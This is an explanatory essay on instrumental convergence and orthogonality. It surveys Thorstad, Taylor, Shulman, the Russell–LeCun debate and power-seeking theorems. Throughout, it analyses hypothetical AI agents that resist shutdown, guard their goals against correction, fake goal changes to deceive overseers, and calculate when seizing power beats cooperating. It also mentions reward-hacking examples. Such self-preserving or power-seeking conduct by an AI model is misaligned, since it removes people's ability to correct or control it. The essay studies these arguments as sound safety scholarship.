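They also suggest that good behaviour could sometimes come from bargaining, without any moral insight. That depends on people being strong enough to be worth bargaining with and able to check the AI's goal. If the AI can fool them, pretending to change its goal would serve its original goal better than actually changing it.

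### Can intelligence change without changing values?

Taylor argues against the idea that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but does not bring all agents to the same values. She uses the writer Nick Land's term "diagonal" for the view that values fully converge.

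One of her arguments is that simple agents cannot be expected-utility maximisers, because the calculations are too hard, while very intelligent agents will tend to become more like maximisers, which would link intelligence to values. This argument relies partly on money-pump arguments, so it has the same problems as Omohundro's version. It also concerns how consistent an agent's preferences are, not what they are about, and a paperclip maximiser can have perfectly consistent preferences.

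Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can often explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines. Machine A makes 100 paperclips in wet weather and none in dry weather. Machine B makes 60 in dry weather and none in wet weather. An agent that thinks wet and dry weather are equally likely, and values every paperclip at 1 point, would choose machine A. So would an agent that thinks the chance of wet weather is two thirds, but values paperclips made in wet weather at half a point each and those made in dry weather at 1 point.

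| Agent | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, all paperclips worth 1 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| Expects wet weather, values wet-weather paperclips less | 2/3 × 50 = 33.3 | 1/3 × 60 = 20 |

Both agents prefer A by the same ratio. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell which beliefs and values each had. Taylor reasons that since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and rightly, because beliefs and values can be hard for an observer to tell apart and still be separate inside the agent. If the agent's designers stored the value of a paperclip in a separate part of the program, they could look it up there.

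Her main model is logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs. Some of these statements can never be proved or disproved, and the procedure could end up giving such a statement any of many different probabilities. It still revises these probabilities as it runs, to make them fit better with the others it has assigned, so they change over time without converging on one correct answer. If an intelligent agent's values behave in this way, they will keep shifting as it thinks, and different agents will end up with different values.

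Taylor thinks human values do behave like this. People who have thought hard about ethics often notice that they treat similar cases differently, and change their views to be more consistent. She also doubts that the human brain has a separate part for values, unaffected by reflection and language. This is good evidence about people, but she accepts that it does not rule out a superintelligence with a separate, fixed goal.

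She answers that Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. As people became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about which paperclips the aliens would pay for. If a desire for paperclips is like those beliefs, it would change too. Yudkowsky could reply that the people in his example want the payment, so they have a reason to find out what the aliens will accept, whereas a paperclip maximiser has only itself to satisfy.

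Taylor argues mainly against the no-extra-difficulty version of orthogonality, though she also thinks her arguments cast some doubt on the possibility version. She does not conclude that a superintelligence would be good. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that aligning AI is as important as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and people would endorse only some of them. Taylor's rough guess is that values are only "3 degrees off" from diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what exactly that number measures.

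### Would competition favour intelligence for its own sake?

In online debate in 2026, some critics pushed the argument further towards Land's view. They accepted that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but thought it would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. They argued that every time its understanding of the world changed, the maximiser would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. A rival that only wanted to become more capable could skip this work and put the effort into improving itself.

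A paperclip maximiser could also put off making paperclips and spend its time on science and gathering resources, so it need not fall far behind its rivals. How much any handicap matters depends on its size and, as Christiano pointed out, on how many rivals the AI has and how long the contest lasts. The handicap might not matter at all if one AI took control early. The critics answered that even an AI with no rivals would have to keep improving to repair itself, control its descendants and deal with new threats. However, a paperclip maximiser could do all of this in order to make more paperclips.

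Defenders also objected that orthogonality was never a claim about which minds would win a competition. They are right about the possibility and no-extra-cost versions, which concern the minds someone could design. But the selection argument is relevant to the likelihood version, because it gives a reason to expect some goals more often than others. Even so, it offers people little reassurance, because an AI that wanted only to become more intelligent would have as much use for their energy and raw materials as a paperclip maximiser would.

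## If power is useful for most goals, will agents seek it?

Most people would find more money and influence useful, but few try to take over a country. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe moves too quickly from the fact that power is useful to the prediction that AI systems will seize it.

"Power" has a broad meaning in this debate. Tarsney points out that survival, resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's ability to pursue its goals, so most items on Bostrom's list count as kinds of power. Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the concept explicitly, but many later writers made it central to the argument.

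### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the one name "instrumental convergence":

- Goal Realization: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose power.

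Bostrom's definition contains the first two claims and joins them with the word "implying". Several later writers state only that certain things are useful, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, because an AI that only sometimes sought a little more computing power would not threaten humanity.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. Very few people seek total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, not just because they would expect to fail.

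Money is useful for his goals, so the usefulness claim is true of him. It does not predict a robbery because it covers only one goal at a time, while he has several and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a related objection. In convergence scenarios, the agent usually has one overriding goal that determines everything else it wants. Evolution instead gave humans a great variety of separate mechanisms, such as hunger and pain, that only roughly track reproductive success.

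Other philosophers have found similar gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from the claim that many agents would improve their chances of achieving their goals by preserving themselves, and points out that concluding that AI systems would be catastrophically hard for people to shut down requires further assumptions. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers two kinds of theory about what it means to promote a goal, and finds that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

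### When would an AI gain by turning on people?

Carl Shulman, who took the risk seriously, raised an early version of this doubt in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might be able to overpower humanity but could not be confident of doing so, because a lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to try.

The AI has to compare the score it expects from cooperating with the score it expects from an attack that might fail. Suppose it scores 100 if it takes over, 0 if it tries and fails, and 60 if it cooperates. An attack with a 50% chance of success has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the AI does better by cooperating. It does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%.

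Shulman suggested two ways for people to make cooperation more attractive to an AI. They could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between cooperating and winning. If they raised the AI's score for cooperating from 60 to 80, it would need a better than 80% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. They could also build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, such as an AI that wants ten computers and would gain nothing by conquering the world once it had them.

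Neither proposal helps much with a paperclip maximiser. If a takeover would bring it 1,000 times as many paperclips as cooperation, and failure would bring it none, it should attack with any chance of success above 0.1%. Shulman's argument is therefore most reassuring about AI systems that have modest goals or stand to lose a lot if they fail.

### Is the desire for dominance a separate motive?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected on different grounds in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 essay in *Popular Science*. He argued that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans evolved by competing with one another, so human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and collect resources. An intelligent machine designed by people need not have that desire.

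Pinker holds that being intelligent is different from wanting any particular thing, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that a machine without ambition could still have a use for power. Pinker's argument would be a good reply if they had claimed instead that machines would be ambitious. Omohundro's vocabulary may have contributed to the misunderstanding. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, notes that some readers have objected to his words "want" and "try" as well as to "drive".

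In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made much the same case as Pinker. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, where Stuart Russell and others disputed it in the comments. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the discussion.

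#### What Russell and LeCun disagreed about

Russell answered with a very small mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan in this model is still to press the button, however small the risk from the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will interfere, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 points on average and pressing the button is worth 1.

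Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond to this point. LeCun had several answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive, so its owner can turn it off.
- Only extraordinarily foolish people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- Designers could add new terms to the objective when they saw unexpected bad behaviour, much as education and laws shape what people want.
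- People could build a second machine whose only purpose was to stop the first, and the specialist would win if it had similar computing power.

Zador doubted that pressing the button would be the best plan outside Russell's model. People might retaliate or have other robots to protect them. If pressing the button carried a 5% risk that somebody would stop the robot, pressing it would be worth only 0.95, and the robot should leave the person alone. Russell replied that this changed the example. He had set out to show that the worrying behaviour does not depend on built-in emotions, so the argument that nobody needs to build them in was beside the point.

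Russell was right that self-preservation does not have to be built in. LeCun nearly conceded this in his first answer, where he said when the robot's reason to survive would end but did not deny that it would have one. Their real disagreement was over whether competent engineers would give a powerful machine an objective as bare as "fetch the coffee".

Alexander Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* and others that the whole exchange was confused. He thought the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the real world and the objectives an AI might have. Russell had described one case in which it is the best plan and Zador several in which it isn't, but such examples don't establish that probability.

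One commenter on *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* attributed the disagreement to a difference in working habits. In the commenter's view, researchers used to solving problems by experiment expect to deal with this one the same way, and Russell would have to show them why it is important to have a theory first in this case.

### Systems that do one job and stop

The engineer Eric Drexler made a broader version of LeCun's point about the delivered coffee in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He questioned the assumption that highly capable AI would be a single agent with long-term goals. People could instead develop many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design machine parts and a third check the designs. The translation service's task would give it no reason to keep running after it finished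 a document. Together, the services could do what people want from a superintelligence, although no single one would have a plan for the world.

Responsible Intelligent Systems had argued in its blog post the year before that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its designers let it search. It made an exception for programs whose options already extend beyond the game. Its example was a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. If people teach the drone chess, it argued, they should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

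The dispute is then about which kind of system people will build. Tarsney expects them to build increasingly independent agents. A language model on its own is not much of an agent, but developers can put it inside a larger program that accepts an objective in ordinary language, makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts it to what happens. Such a system can replace human labour, which gives companies a strong reason to build it.

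Some jobs that companies most want done, such as running a delivery network, also have no natural end. Even a bounded job gives a system some reason to avoid being interrupted before it finishes. But Drexler's point still matters, because a system with an hour to finish its work has little use for a power station that takes years to build.

### The timing problem

LeCun expected designers to add terms to a machine's objective as problems appeared. If Bostrom is right about goal-content integrity, a robot whose only goal is coffee has a reason to stop designers from changing its objective, since the change could lead to less coffee.

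In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (July 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject Bostrom's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes an instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that someone who gives up an end does not break this requirement at any time.

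One of their examples, as simplified by a critic, concerns a woman called Marian who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight if she doesn't. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it half finished.

Marian worked towards a blue wall on the first day, when she wanted one, and stopped on the second day, when she no longer wanted one. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she was never instrumentally irrational.

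The natural reply is that Marian was irrational not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she would not finish it unless she kept her goal. The three authors call this the "delay objection". They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of something she needs, for instance by throwing away her paint. They make an exception when the thing she needs is the goal itself, because by the time she fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic answers, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, that instrumental irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal while one has it, rather than failing to achieve it, and that Marian still had her goal when she ignored the button.

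The critic seems to be right if Marian wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow. The authors' view fits better if she wants only to succeed at the goals she has at each moment. Another commenter's example illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips today whatever it does. It can either keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or adopt the goal of making cakes and make ten cakes tomorrow.

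| How the agent scores tomorrow | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has tomorrow | 20 | 20 |

An agent that judges the future by its current goal will refuse to switch goals. One that judges it by the goal it will have later has no reason to refuse, but it also has a reason to give itself a goal it can achieve without effort. Southan denied that his argument relies on this second way of judging. In his view, giving up a goal doesn't have to satisfy the agent, as long as it leaves none of the agent's goals unmet.

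He conceded that preserving a goal usually is instrumentally rational, and denied only that instrumental rationality requires it. He found it plausible that AI systems would keep their goals for other reasons, for example because developers end up building systems that care about things the way Gandhi cared about not killing. But that argument applies only to particular kinds of AI, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted one that would cover even a completely alien mind. The timing problem makes little difference for a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist over the whole future, because its current goal already includes future paperclips.

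### What defenders can say

Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because his other values count against it. An AI might have very few such values, and Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, notes that indifference to people can be enough to make a highly capable system dangerous. Similarly, a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat doesn't want power over the frogs. He drains it because he wants the land, can take it easily, and has no other values that stop him.

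Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough even if the AI were not completely indifferent to the harm of people losing power. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives that harm far too little weight. In "rapid swamping", it may give the harm considerable weight, but it can realistically achieve so much of something else it values that the harm no longer affects its choice.

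Suppose an AI scores 1 point for every million paperclips and loses 1,000 points if humanity loses power. A takeover that would bring it an extra 100 million paperclips is worth only 100 points, so the AI leaves people in charge. If it could use a whole planet's metal to make a million billion paperclips, a takeover would be worth a billion points and the penalty would hardly matter. But if its score for paperclips could never rise above 500, no number of paperclips would make up for the penalty. The same concern for people can therefore restrain an AI that has little to gain from a takeover but fail to restrain one that has a lot to gain.

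Whether agents will seek power also depends on their opportunities. Tarsney argues that convergence often predicts little about ordinary choices, because we cannot always tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. A large sum of money might be more useful for one goal and a seat in government for another. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that power would let it do almost anything. However, Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off some options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to deal with.

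Defenders can also object that Thorstad asks for too much. His strongest claim is about "a wide range" of agents, but Carlsmith's argument needs only some of the systems that people deploy to seek power in a dangerous way. Suppose people deploy 50 powerful systems and each has an independent 2% chance of trying to take over. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, even though each system is very unlikely to try. This objection is fair, but defenders then need evidence about the goals of the systems people actually deploy, because the fact that power is useful can't establish the 2% figure. An attempt might also fail, especially if the other 49 systems help to stop it.

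Thorstad thinks this evidence is missing. Some misalignment is almost certain, but a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned and harmless. Researchers have found clearer failures in simple systems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that more capable systems could also learn the wrong goals, but says that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He also thinks that language models' understanding of morality makes extreme failures less likely, and that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not supply the missing evidence.

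He concludes that the leading arguments have not established the catastrophic claim, but he does not conclude that the claim is false. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply between June 2026, when his paper appeared, and early October. The closest thing to one is Tarsney's June 2025 paper, which discusses earlier work by Thorstad. Tarsney agrees that the critics had exposed a lack of support for the idea that agents seek power by default. He tries to defend that idea only in part, and says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe.

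### Which goals would make an agent seek dangerous power?

Both sides could accept the more limited claim that an agent is likely to seek a dangerous amount of power if its goals meet certain conditions and it has a good enough chance of succeeding.

- **The goal is long-term.** Gathering power takes time, and the benefits come later. An AI that cares about the next hour will rarely find a takeover worth starting, while one that cares about the next thousand years can afford to spend decades preparing for it.
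- **The goal is unbounded, or at least very large.** The agent must keep finding more of something significantly better. The AI that wants only 32 paperclips soon has nothing left to gain that would justify a risk.
- **Other values constrain the goal only weakly.** The agent must care little about harming people, breaking rules or disobeying instructions, or care about its main goal so much more that these concerns do not change what it does.

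For an agent to seek power, power must also help with its goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. Even if that goal lasted forever and overrode everything else the AI cared about, it would still limit how powerful the AI became.

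## What have mathematical proofs about power-seeking shown?

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal case for instrumental convergence with proofs. These proofs, known as power-seeking theorems, are meant to show that most goals favour gaining power or keeping options open. Each proof is about a simplified world in which an agent's goal and possible actions are exactly defined. Most of the disagreement is about whether real AI systems resemble these agents.

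### An agent that uses what it does not care about

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that space contains so many resources that powerful machines would leave people alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests claims like this with a model universe made of separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are possible only with particular resources. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

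Their simplest example is a universe of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about a region of four 0s, and people live in another region of four unburned cells. If it leaves the people's cells alone, it can get at most two 1s, by burning two of its own cells to change the other two. If it burns all four of the people's cells, it has enough energy to change all four of its own into 1s.

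Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will always use a region it is indifferent to if doing so returns at least as many resources as it takes and the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere. This still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region. In the example, the people's cells are worth two extra points. If the agent also assigned up to 1.5 points to the state of the people's region, leaving it alone would bring at most 3.5 points in total, while burning everything would still bring at least 4. If the agent assigned up to 3 points, it might leave the region alone.

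An agent that cares more about the people's region is not necessarily safe for them either. If it wants 1s there, it will change the region's 0s into 1s or burn them for energy, regardless of the arrangement the people preferred.

In answer to Tipler, an agent can use the Earth's resources as well as those of space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. Anyone who expects a machine indifferent to people to leave the Earth alone has to argue that the machine would lose more than it gained by using the Earth's resources.

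This is a good reply to Tipler, but the model makes the conclusion easy to reach. In the model, extra resources can never hurt the agent, the agent knows the result of every plan, and nobody retaliates unless the modeller adds retaliation to the rules of a region. The two researchers say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. They also accept that the agent would trade with people if trade brought in more than force, and they think it is reasonable to assume that it would, as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

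### The parts of a Markov decision problem

The best-known power-seeking theorems come from Alexander Turner and four co-authors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted results that would hold for many goals at once. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. The model, a Markov decision problem, has four main parts:

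- **States** are the situations the agent can be in. Turner's version has a finite number of them.
- **Actions** take the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.
- **Reward** is a number attached to each state, which the agent collects whenever it is there.
- **The discount factor**, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

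A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The optimal policy collects the highest total discounted reward. The reward function, which gives the reward for each state, takes the place of a final goal, so two agents with different goals are in the same world but receive different rewards for its states. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula for the power an agent has in state s is:

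POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s, so it measures how well the agent could achieve one particular goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. Averaging over many reward functions then gives a measure of the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

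Suppose each state's reward is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there will choose the one with the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards is 2/3 on average, so the agent's power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

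An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. A castaway alone on an island has more power with a boat than without one. The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, although it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win it. In an appendix, they give a second version of the formula for agents that know only some of their options.

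### Shuffling the rewards

An average over reward functions depends on which ones are included. If all of them gave the highest reward to being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state. To avoid choosing particular reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and assign them to the states in every possible order. They count a claim as true for "most" reward functions if, for every set of rewards, at least as many assignments support it as oppose it.

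Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example based on the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and finish at either a cherry or an apple. The reward depends only on where the player ends up, and the possible rewards are 10, 5 and 0.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
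| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six deals, or one in three. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can stop at a shutdown state or go on to any of n others. Each of the n + 1 states gets the highest reward equally often, so shutdown is best in 1 of every n + 1 deals, or 1 in 100 if there are 99 other states. This result holds for rewards of any size, as long as they are all different, and doesn't assume that the agent fears death.

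The example depends on the agent caring only about where it ends up. If it has to go through a single doorway to reach the 99 other states, and cares only about its next reward, it will compare the doorway with shutdown and choose shutdown in half of the deals.

The figure of 1 in 100 is also a share of deals, so it is the probability that an agent prefers shutdown only if every deal is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some deals may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

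### The two theorems

Suppose a museum has two separate wings, and the east wing has the same layout as the west wing plus one extra room. Every route through the west wing then has a matching route through the east. If some arrangement of rewards makes the west wing the better choice, swapping the rewards between matching rooms makes the east wing better. The east wing is therefore the better choice under at least as many arrangements as the west, and possibly more because of the extra room.

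The theorems generalise this:

1. **States with more options tend to have more power.** If everything the agent could do from one state has a match among the things it could do from another, the second state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and one part contains a matching copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger part is optimal for at least as many reward functions.

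Both results hold for every discount factor, but few real environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a broader result for extremely patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent will not settle permanently in any given state if it has others to choose from. It might still pass through a state where it could have stayed, but it could never leave shutdown, so it will tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

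Even in this model, agents do not always take the option with the most power. Suppose a longer route lets the agent reach any of three final states, and a shorter route lets it reach only two of them. With random rewards, the longer route gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But the agent has a reason to take it only if the best state is the one that the shorter route can't reach, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the shorter route gets it to the best state sooner.

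Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Real agents seldom see everything relevant or act optimally. The researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power from anyone else.

### Agents that are not optimal

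No real system finds the best policy in a complicated world, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards it receives, can redirect it from one kind of result to another. For example, a program that always presses the same button is not retargetable.

Their main theorem is another counting argument. Suppose that for every setting that leads Pac-Man to die, there are n ways of swapping its values that make him survive, and that these swaps never produce the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the table above, n is 2, and Pac-Man survives in four deals and dies in two.

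The result depends on whether the agent cares about its moves or about their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a player of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* who has five possible moves and will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to the moves themselves, climbing down is best in only one out of five assignments, so he dies in most of them. If rewards are assigned to what he might see much later in the game, climbing down is best in most assignments, because he must be alive to see nearly all of it.

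They also suggest that better training methods make agents easier to retarget. An early game-playing system called DQN could not get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not get it to fetch them. A system that explores well can learn to fetch whichever item brings the most reward. They speculate that once agents can learn long enough sequences of real-world actions, most reward settings would produce power-seeking agents. But people choose the settings, and the number of bad ones does not determine which one they will choose.

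#### Two steps towards trained systems

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent that first faces possible shutdown after training. Many goals would have produced exactly the same rewards during training, so Krakovna and Kramar shuffle rewards only in ways that leave the training rewards unchanged. They swap the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects only once in their model, with the reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to.

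If γ is 0.9, collecting a reward at every step is worth ten times as much as collecting it once. If shutdown is worth 10 and the other state 0.2, the agent gets 10 from shutting down and only 2 from carrying on. After the swap, it gets 0.2 from shutting down and 100 from carrying on. But if shutdown is worth 1 and the other state 0.5, the agent prefers to carry on both before and after the swap. Swapping the rewards therefore turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that fits the training equally well and favours carrying on, but some goals that favour carrying on still do so after the swap.

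This improves on the earlier theorems because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out, but it still counts the remaining goals without giving the probability that training produces each one.

Turner himself warned against assuming that trained systems want reward. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely, and refer to his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It argues that reward changes a system during training but does not ensure that the system will try to get reward in new situations. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore not describe the agents that reward produces. They also list cases in which their own results give no cause for concern:

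- The AI's goals match human interests.
- Changing its settings would not redirect it.
- Its settings affect only which actions it prefers, not which final outcomes.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems, mainly those of Turner and colleagues, in an argument for catastrophe.

#### Avoiding shutdown is not seizing control

The theorems concern avoiding shutdown. In an argument for catastrophe, they help explain why people could not simply switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent might want it in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

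He is right about what the theorems prove. Defenders could reply that an agent determined never to be switched off would need some control over the people who might do it. This is plausible for an agent that can overpower them, but the proofs don't show it. In the basic model, nobody is trying to shut the agent down, and shutdown is a state it can decline to enter.

#### Dreamland

Thorstad then asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around inside but never leave. All it can do there is something like counting sheep, with a different number in each state.

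The theorems' reasoning implies that most agents should now choose Dreamland. With one shutdown state and nine others, shutdown is best in 1 deal out of 10. With 90 Dreamland states and the same nine others, a Dreamland state is best in 90 deals out of 99, or about 91%. If agents would behave this way, designers could solve the problem by telling them about Dreamland. If they would not, presumably because one sheep-counting state is much like another, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

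The second answer is much more believable, and I think this objection is the most damaging of the three. If the agent gives every Dreamland state the same reward, those states count as one and the share falls back to 1 in 10, so the count depends on how finely someone divides up the world. The states outside Dreamland may well differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how much energy the agent has or what it has built. But a defender who makes this argument is relying on a claim about what agents are likely to care about, which is not part of the theorem.

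#### Shuffled goals are not actual goals

Finally, most of the reward functions produced by shuffling values among outcomes are ones that no actual agent has. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffles in which he does something terrible, but it does not make him any more dangerous. He thinks that, similarly, a superintelligence with a fair ability to learn values, trained on reasonable data, would not end up with harmful values just because many such values are possible.

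This objection refutes anyone who treats the share of deals as a forecast. It is weaker against Krakovna and Kramar, whose swaps all fit the agent's training. Thorstad also relies on an assumption that, like the one he criticizes, cannot be settled by shuffling rewards. He assumes that training would steer an AI away from harmful goals about as reliably as his upbringing steered him away from robbery.

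### What follows from random desires?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent with random desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later.

A simple example illustrates each tendency. An agent that can have either outcome A or outcome B for certain gains nothing by flipping a coin between them, because the flip is never better than the outcome it prefers. An agent that can decide later between A and B will usually do better than one that must settle for C, because C is the best of the three only a third of the time if desires are random.

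Gallow does not find a similar tendency to seek power, and thinks these biases give at most weak support to the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad highlights one reason for this, which is that an agent that favours keeping its options open need not try to maximise the chance that they stay open. For example, someone who prefers a job with several possible career paths does not necessarily spend her life guarding against everything that might close one of them.

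Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. A definition needs more content than this before we can use it to predict behaviour.

#### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney assumes less about the agent's goals than the earlier theorems do. His agents move through a decision tree rather than collecting rewards step by step. The tree is a finite diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over these outcomes, and Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of these distributions.

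He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the money-pump arguments that all advanced agents will do so. Its utility function is random, subject to three conditions: no outcome is more likely than any other to get a high score, no pattern of scores is ruled out in advance, and the agent does not value every outcome equally.

"A wider range" can mean several things, and his results depend on which one applies:

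- **The agent keeps everything it could do before and gains something new.** It is then more likely than not to choose the extra power. Suppose one path leads only to A and the other to a choice between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second path, and one that prefers A picks a path at random, so the second path gets chosen three quarters of the time.
- **The agent's abilities grow in every direction.** Perhaps it could previously give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, with the rest split equally between the other two, and extra money or computing power raises this to 60%. Whatever it wants, it can now do better, so it is almost certain to choose the extra power.
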